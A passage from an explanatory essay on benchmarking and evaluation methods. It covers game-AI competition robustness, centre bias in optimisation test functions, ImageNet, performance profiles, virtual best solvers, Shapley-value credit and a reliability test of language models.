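Under the competition's points system, the sample tree search rose from joint fourth place to first in all three experiments. Return42 and YOLOBOT rely partly on planning a route in advance, and one unexpected move can ruin such a plan. Tree search was less affected because it estimates the value of an action from many simulated continuations. The genetic algorithm was just as simple but stayed in the lower half of the ranking, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result. In a separate experiment that reduced the value of distant rewards, the genetic algorithm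 rose to third, behind OLETS and the tree search.

The winners had evidently come to depend on accurate controls and an accurate simulator. This was reasonable because the contest supplied both, and few games ignore a quarter of the player's commands. The study covered only four games. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues still considered the competition a fairly robust benchmark, because some programs did better than others under nearly all the conditions. However, the official ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a program for a robot whose motors sometimes slip.

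### Centre bias in numerical optimisation

A fixed test can have a similar effect in a field where nobody declares a winner. Researchers in numerical optimisation develop methods for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, and often compare them on a familiar set of test functions. Most of these functions have their lowest point at or near zero in every coordinate, which is also the centre of the search region. A method that drifts towards the centre will therefore score well even if it is bad at searching.

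The simplest such function adds up the squares of the coordinates:

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₃₀²

Suppose a test function is the sum of the squares of 30 coordinates, each between −100 and 100, so its lowest point is at zero. A useless method could halve every coordinate at each step without evaluating the function. After 20 steps, a coordinate that started at 100 would be below 0.0001, and the method would seem to have found the lowest point. If we move the lowest point by 20 in every coordinate, the method still converges to zero, where the function now has a value of 30 × 20² = 12,000.

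Jakub Kůdela drew attention to this problem in 2022. A follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), tests for it by running each method on the standard functions and on shifted copies, then dividing its error on the shifted copies by its error on the originals. This ratio should be close to 1 for a method with no centre bias. A method counts as biased if the geometric mean of its ratios is greater than 10. Of 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022, 47 failed, the earliest from 2012.

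The bias spread even though better tests were available. According to *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020), new sets of test functions had been shifting the lowest point since 2005. Several of these sets came from contests at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation, a major conference in the field. But many researchers built their own tests from well-known functions and could choose the old, unshifted ones, so the contests were a better guide in this field than researchers' own tests.

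Researchers could benefit from the bias without knowing about it. A researcher who tries many variations of a method and keeps those that improve the score will tend to keep any that pull the search towards the centre. Automated design carries the same risk. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026) applies Kůdela's test to optimisers designed with the help of language models. It also runs a version in which the lowest point stays at zero but the search region extends further on one side, so zero is no longer the centre. This distinguishes methods that favour the centre from methods that favour the number zero.

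### The narrowing of machine learning

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make a much broader claim about benchmarking. They used interviews and computational analyses to study how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). They credit this concentration with great achievements but think it has held back work on problems such as making models explainable and energy-efficient.

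Most sciences judge work through peer review and citation, and agreement forms gradually as researchers weigh several qualities. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts this with AI research, where benchmarks are central. Benchmarks evaluate work quickly, but usually on only one or two qualities, such as accuracy. Deep learning suits this system because its accuracy tends to rise with more data and computing power. Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers need a record score for a prestigious publication, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a proven method.

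*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises evidence that several approaches, including support vector machines, Bayesian networks and boosting, faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014. Research has also concentrated on fewer datasets. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch discussed a study that measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and approaches 1 if nearly everyone uses the same one.

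It is hard to show that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Researchers may have abandoned the older methods because deep learning was better at what people wanted, such as recognising speech and translating text. They would then probably have switched under any reasonable system of evaluation. Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for only part of the change, and we can't tell from the history of one field how large that part was.

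Contests gave people a good reason to keep using boosting while academic interest moved elsewhere. Boosting combines many simple predictors, often small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Chen and Guestrin reported in 2016 that, of the 29 winning entries described on Kaggle's blog the previous year, 17 used their boosting program XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks. Many Kaggle contests involve ordinary tables of business data, on which boosting does very well.

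### How a contest revived neural networks

The 2012 ImageNet challenge is the best-known case of a contest bringing back a neglected method. Programs could suggest five categories for each photograph and made an error if the right one was not among them. Earlier winners had mostly relied on hand-designed visual features, and the best error rate had fallen only from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011.

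In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional neural network that learned its own features from the photographs. Networks of this type had existed since the 1980s, but most computer vision researchers did not use them. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The test was too large for chance to explain the gap, and sceptics could not easily dismiss the result because all the teams were scored against the same hidden answers.

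The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the contest as a striking showcase for deep learning. Hardt goes further in the article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calling the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". Within two years, nearly all the teams in the contest were using neural networks, which is strong evidence that ranking does not always protect established methods.

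ImageNet also lacked an important part of the process Hooker described, because its makers collected photographs from the web by category, not from papers in which older methods had succeeded. They collected more than a million training images, which suited a method that learns its own features and helped the contest reveal the strength of neural networks. On the much smaller datasets common a few years earlier, the network might well have lost.

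The General Video Game AI competition gave a smaller boost to an approach outside its mainstream. YBCriber, which won a 2015 round, used a method from classical planning that ignores any simulated state in which nothing new has happened. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, this method beat Monte-Carlo tree search on many games but not on puzzles, where a version that ignores fewer states did better.

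The ImageNet result also fits Koch and Peterson's account, because the rush to neural networks began with a ranking. A contest can show that a neglected method is better and then encourage everyone to adopt it. This is useful if the method is better for most purposes, but it leaves fewer people working on the alternatives, including some that might be better for other tasks or might improve with more work.

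AlexNet and YBCriber were already good enough to win when their makers entered them. Hooker's concern was partly about less developed methods, which lose to polished rivals and might need years of work to catch up. Successful contests provide little evidence about these methods, because hardly anyone hears of the ones researchers abandoned. Neural networks needed decades of development, much of it while they were out of favour, and some researchers had to keep working on them without the encouragement of a high rank.

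## What an evaluation without a winner can report

A benchmark without a winner still has to help readers choose between systems or understand them. A table of scores alone does this poorly, because it rarely shows why a system did well on one test case and badly on another, or what resources the result required. Researchers have proposed several ways to report more, though some of these still produce rankings.

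### Describing the test and the system

Volz and Naujoks list ten requirements for a benchmark of game-playing programs. One is that its makers should try not to favour particular algorithms or types of problem, and should disclose any bias they choose deliberately. Others help readers interpret and compare the results by calling for an understanding of the problems, baselines for the scores, and a clear account of how complex each solution is and what resources it requires.

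When a game is used as a test, Volz and Naujoks want its description to state what the program must do, which abilities this takes, what information the program receives and under what limits it works. Small changes to any of these can alter the test completely. A chess program is given the position of every piece and can search through possible moves, but if the organisers hid some of the pieces, it would have to plan under uncertainty. A program that receives the screen as raw pixels must interpret the image before it can play, a step it can skip if it receives a list of objects instead.

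They suggest connecting scores with abilities by choosing an ability first and then finding tasks that require it to different degrees. A test of working memory might use versions of one game with two, four or eight hidden objects to remember. If a program's score drops sharply between four and eight, that suggests a limit on its memory, which an average over unrelated games would hide.

A score is hard to interpret without baselines. A score of 60 is much less impressive if a program that moves at random gets 55 than if it gets 5. Volz and Naujoks recommend testing a random player, some standard methods and, ideally, a few people. They also prefer absolute measures, such as the share of games won against a fixed set of opponents. Results against whichever rivals entered a competition are hard to interpret once the rivals change.

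An evaluation can report the resources each program used, including hardware, running time and the number of calls to a simulator, with training counted separately from play. It can also report the human knowledge that programmers built in, since a program full of hand-written rules for one game may be of little use in another.

Volz and Naujoks left these proposals for future work to test. They could not offer a complete classification of game tasks, and noted that cognitive scientists had not agreed on one either. The requirement to disclose bias is also limited, because benchmark makers can disclose only the biases they know about, and the centre bias of the old optimisation tests went unnoticed for a long time. Volz and Naujoks therefore want people to keep checking benchmarks for hidden bias and to extend them when they find it.

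### Changing one thing at a time

Hooker wanted a bigger change, replacing races between algorithms with controlled experiments in which only one component, or one feature of the problem, varies.

The main example concerns SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. Many of them pick a variable, try it as both true and false, and simplify the formula each time. The branching rule determines which variable to pick and which value to try first. To test whether this rule matters, a researcher should compare programs that differ only in that rule.

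A study by Hooker and Vinay went further and asked why some rules are better. Good rules might make the remaining formula more likely to have a solution, or they might simplify it as much as possible. Hooker and Vinay modeled both explanations mathematically and used the models to predict which rules would do well. Experiments clearly refuted the first set of predictions and were consistent with the second.

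The programs in this study were slower than the best published ones and would have lost a contest, because the researchers had left out every refinement that might obscure the effect of the rule. Hooker also recommended counting the steps in the search instead of measuring time, since the predictions from both explanations were about the size of the search, and a count doesn't depend on the computer or the programmer's skill.

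Researchers can vary problems in the same controlled way. In a factorial design, they list features that might matter, such as a problem's size, density and whether it has a solution, and generate a set of problems for every combination. Three features with three levels each give 27 sets. Suppose rule A needs half as many steps as rule B on sparse problems and twice as many on dense ones. The winner of a contest would depend on its mix of sparse and dense problems, while a factorial experiment would show that density explains the difference.

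The researcher still has to guess which features matter. Random formulas tend to be hard when the ratio of clauses to variables is close to a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty, probably because they contain structures that almost never arise at random.

Controlled experiments also give a buyer little direct help, because their problems are deliberately unrealistic. A game studio, for example, wants to know how a finished program will do on its own game. Hooker accepted this limitation and thought benchmarks were suitable for developing products, but not for research into why algorithms work.

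### How to read a performance profile

In numerical optimisation, researchers often report results as a performance profile, a curve showing the share of its targets an algorithm has reached as it uses more computing effort. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) explains how the benchmarking platform of that name produces these curves.

COCO measures an algorithm's effort by counting how many times it evaluates the test function. Each function has a series of targets, each closer to the function's lowest possible value than the last. In one example, 51 targets range from within 100 of the lowest value to within 0.00000001 of it. COCO records how many evaluations the algorithm needs to reach each target, so a single run in this example gives up to 51 results. It repeats this on about 15 versions of the function with the lowest point in different places, which also removes the advantage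 of methods that drift towards the centre.

Hansen and colleagues fix a target value and count the evaluations an algorithm needs to reach it. This is easier to interpret than fixing the number of evaluations and measuring how close the algorithm gets to the lowest value. Getting twice as close may be easy on one function and very hard on another, but needing half as many evaluations means the same thing on every function. If some runs fail, they divide the total number of evaluations in all runs by the number of successes. Suppose three runs reach a target after 200, 300 and 400 evaluations and a fourth stops after 600 without reaching it. The average runtime is 1,500/3 = 500 evaluations, which estimates how many evaluations the algorithm would need if it were restarted until it succeeded.

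The table below shows an invented profile for two algorithms. Each number is the percentage of targets an algorithm reached. Half the targets belong to smooth functions and half to rugged ones.

| Evaluations | X, all | Y, all | X, smooth | Y, smooth | X, rugged | Y, rugged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
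| 100,000 | 55 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 80 |

One way to read a profile is to start from the number of evaluations available. With 1,000 evaluations, X reaches 50 percent of all targets and Y only 20 percent, but with 100,000, Y is far ahead. An engineer whose evaluations are one-minute simulations can run 1,000 of them in 17 hours, while 100,000 would take more than two months, so X is the natural choice unless the function is known to be rugged.

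The other way is to start from a share of targets and compare how many evaluations X and Y need to reach it. If X reaches half of the targets after 1,000 evaluations and Y after 10,000, X is ten times faster to that level, but not necessarily on the same problems. In this example, X has reached 90 percent of the smooth targets and 10 percent of the rugged ones, while Y has reached 60 and 40 percent. Seeing this difference requires separate curves for each group.

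COCO draws separate curves for groups of functions with similar properties. It never combines results for different numbers of dimensions, because users know how many variables their problem has and can choose an algorithm accordingly. A good general rule for benchmarks is not to average over anything the user already knows, because doing so discards information the user could have acted on.

The profile also addresses one of Volz and Naujoks's complaints about competitions, that a ranking under one time limit may not hold under another. They mention measuring over many budgets at once as a promising idea to borrow from optimisation.

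Some researchers use "performance profile" more narrowly, for a curve that compares each algorithm's time with that of the fastest one on the same problem. Such a curve can change when a faster algorithm is added. A companion paper on the whole platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), prefers the simpler curves with absolute numbers. It also reports that an assessment can involve up to 150,000 runtimes, which makes some summary necessary.

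### The virtual best solver

Hansen and colleagues add a curve for an imaginary algorithm. For each function, number of dimensions and target, it uses the result of whichever algorithm from a 2009 workshop had the best average runtime. The imaginary algorithm was two to three times faster than the best individual algorithm at each point of the plot. Such a system is called a virtual best solver, and its lead over the real entrants measures how much they complement one another.

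In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues applied this idea to the 2011 SAT Competition. They compared each category's gold medallist with the virtual best solver and with SATzilla, a real portfolio that examines a formula and chooses a solver for it. The table gives the percentage of formulas each solved.

| Category | Gold medallist | SATzilla | Virtual best solver |
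|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7 | 75.3 | 84.7 |
| Crafted | 54.3 | 66.0 | 76.3 |
| Random | 68.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |

In the crafted category, the entrants together could solve 22 percentage points more of the formulas than the winner alone. SATzilla achieved about half of this gain, and 90 percent of the corresponding gain in the random category. The comparison favors SATzilla because Xu and colleagues trained it on results from the same competition, though they always tested it on formulas they had left out of the training.

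Nobody can run the virtual best solver on a new problem, because the right entrant can be identified only once all the results are known. It can also make luck look like complementarity. Suppose ten randomised solvers each independently have a 50 percent chance of solving any formula. The virtual best solver would solve 99.9 percent of the formulas. Running all ten in parallel would match that with ten times as much computation, but a portfolio that had to choose one solver for each formula would still solve only 50 percent.

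### Who deserves the credit

We can ask how much each entrant contributes to the virtual best solver. Here is a small example with ten test cases, one of which nobody solves.

| Solver | Cases solved | Count | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 1 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| R | 8 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By count, R is last. A solver's marginal contribution is the number of cases the group would lose without it:

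marginal contribution of i = v(all solvers) − v(all solvers except i)

Here v is the number of cases that at least one member of a group can solve. Together the three solvers solve nine cases. Without P they lose only case 7, without Q they lose nothing, and without R they lose cases 8 and 9, so R now ranks first.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit, averages over every order in which the solvers could join the group. Each solver gets credit for the cases it adds to those that the earlier arrivals could already solve:

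φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Cᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Cᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n solvers, and Cᵢ is the set of solvers that join before i. P adds seven cases in the half of the orders where it joins before Q and one case in the other half, so its value is (7 + 1)/2 = 4. Q adds six cases if it joins before P and none otherwise, so its value is 3. R always adds two, so its value is 2. The values sum to nine, the number of cases the group can solve. When the score is a simple count like this, a quicker way to get the same values is to split the one point for each solved case equally among the solvers that solved it.

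The three measures have different uses. The count is useful to someone who can install only one solver and expects cases like these. The marginal contribution is useful to someone who maintains a portfolio and wants to know how much worse it would perform without a given solver. The Shapley value divides credit for the whole group's performance among the solvers, which might interest a funder or a historian of the field.

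Marginal contribution gives little credit to solvers that are similar to each other. If somebody enters an exact copy of R, the marginal contribution of R falls from 2 to 0, because either copy could replace the other. Its Shapley value falls only to 1. Something similar happened in the 2011 data, where two versions of a solver called March had marginal contributions of 0 and 0.2 percent. Removing both would have left SATzilla unable to solve another 4 percent of the formulas.

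Xu and colleagues measured how much each solver contributed to SATzilla itself, since a real portfolio may fail to use a solver's strengths. The most valuable entrant in the crafted category was Sol, which had come 11th of 24 in the competition. Without it, SATzilla would have solved 8.1 percent fewer formulas. EagleUP accounted for over half of SATzilla's successes in the random category, but SATzilla would have solved only 2.2 percent fewer formulas without it, because other solvers could handle nearly all the same ones.

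In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues calculated all three measures for several SAT competitions. In the 2013 application track, the solver minipure was third from last by count but second by Shapley value. In the 2014 crafted track, SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value. It solved many formulas that few other entrants could, though none that it alone could solve. The measures agreed more closely in the 2014 random track, where one solver came first on all three, and count and Shapley value ranked all the solvers in the same order.

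Both contribution measures depend on which other solvers took part. A pioneering solver's value falls when later solvers do the same things better, even if they use its ideas. A high value therefore applies only to a particular group of solvers at a particular time.

### Difficulty and generality

A system's average score doesn't show how its successes are distributed across tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that a system can raise its average by specialising in one group of tasks without improving on the rest.

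Suppose two programs each pass five of ten games. One passes the five easiest, and the other passes five scattered across the range of difficulty. Their results have the same average and the same variance, because the variance of pass-or-fail scores depends only on the average. We can tell them apart only if we know how difficult each game is.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, estimate this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, a system of ability θ passes a test case with probability

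1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the case and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50 percent. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent when a is 1 and 95 percent when a is 3. A negative a means that weaker systems do better on the case, which warns the makers of the benchmark that something unusual is going on.

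Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add a measure of generality, which is high for a system that succeeds on nearly all problems up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. They compare such a system to a pocket calculator, which people consider general although it can't multiply very long numbers. It would not seem general if it could multiply only even numbers. Like Shapley values, these estimates depend on which systems took the test, so a game's estimated difficulty can fall when a new group of programs is tested.

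### A test of reliability

A user may also need to know how often a system fails at things it can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout, much as in Hooker's controlled experiments. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

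On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. A stricter measure is the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five correct out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The family score is the product of these chances for the four questions. A model with five correct out of six on all four questions would score 83 percent on single tries and about 1 percent on the family.

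Small differences on single tries therefore become large ones on families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent, a gap of 6.6 points. On families, they scored 63.0 and 92.4 percent, a gap of 29.4 points. Kelly and colleagues note that this widening is to be expected. The strict measure mostly reflects the same failures, in a form that suits someone who needs a long series of correct answers.

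It also mixes failures from limited ability with failures from inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9 percent of questions and all four right on 97.5 percent, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time, which reflects limited ability more than inconsistency. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from such questions and half from answers that varied between tries.

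Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at simple questions in everyday use, where the failure rate is probably much lower. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions.

That helps, but new models may inherit the weaknesses of their predecessors. The full panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, using this panel would have produced more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's later models, which may partly explain OpenAI's lead. The published results don't show how large the effect is.

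The human comparison is also partial. The researchers kept only the question families in which at least three of four people had solved the first question, and people answered 90.8 percent of these first questions correctly. The best models scored higher than that on single tries at the full set. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row.

The detailed results are more useful to a buyer than the overall order. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with 73.7 percent of families to 68.9, but Hydrogen led 93.3 to 83.3 on mathematical and symbolic tasks and trailed 47.9 to 62.4 on vision. A firm that processes only text might sensibly prefer the lower-ranked model, although the mathematical category has just 40 families and the margins of error overlap.

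### Can an assessment be unbiased?

No useful benchmark can literally provide the "unbiased assessment" that Volz and Naujoks wrote benchmarks seek. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a test set that favours no method cannot tell methods apart. Humanity's First Exam, for example, has 51 families on vision and 18 on reasoning and language, so vision counts almost three times as much in its overall score. Even a performance profile has weights, because each target counts once, and adding easy targets raises the start of every curve.

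Hooker doubted that anyone would recognise a representative set of problems if they had one. Many real problems are trade secrets, and new ones keep appearing.

Detailed reports are also harder to act on. Volz and Naujoks began with studios that could not afford to find out whether a method suited their games. A page of curves for twenty programs, several types of game and a range of budgets saves a studio from running experiments, but someone still has to study it. A ranking takes a few seconds to read, which is an advantage when the leading system is good at nearly everything.

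Perhaps for this reason, rankings tend to return. Kelly and colleagues list their 18 models in order and run a public leaderboard on Kaggle. Hansen and colleagues combine all the functions into one curve per algorithm, which encourages readers to look for the highest one. Fréchette and colleagues recommend the Shapley value as a scoring rule for competitions, and Xu and colleagues suggest special medals for the solvers that contribute most to a portfolio.

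In the 2007 SAT Competition, TTS won the silver medal ahead of Minisat, although it had solved 39 formulas to Minisat's 72, because the rules rewarded solving formulas that other solvers could not. The organisers dropped that rule for the next competition. In 2018, the Sparkle SAT Challenge ranked solvers by how much each added to a portfolio. Competitions can reward unusual strengths if their organisers choose to, so this benefit isn't unique to evaluations without a winner.

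The best defence of the benchmark is that readers can correct for a bias they know about. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of its tries. Readers who disagree with that choice can use a second set of published scores, which treats refusals and other missing answers as correct. In that set, Claude Opus 5.5's family score rises from 63.0 to 67.4 percent, and three adjacent pairs in the ranking swap places.

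Readers can change the weights too. Suppose a benchmark has ten racing games and two puzzle games. Program F scores 80 on each racing game and 30 on each puzzle game, while program G scores 60 on everything. F has the higher average, about 72 to 60. A studio that makes equal numbers of racing and puzzle games can weight the two types equally, which puts G ahead, 60 to 55.

This correction gives two puzzle games half the weight, so a fluke on either could decide the result. The correction also requires the detailed scores. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent overfitting, so outsiders who suspect a bias within a category can't examine most of the questions in it.
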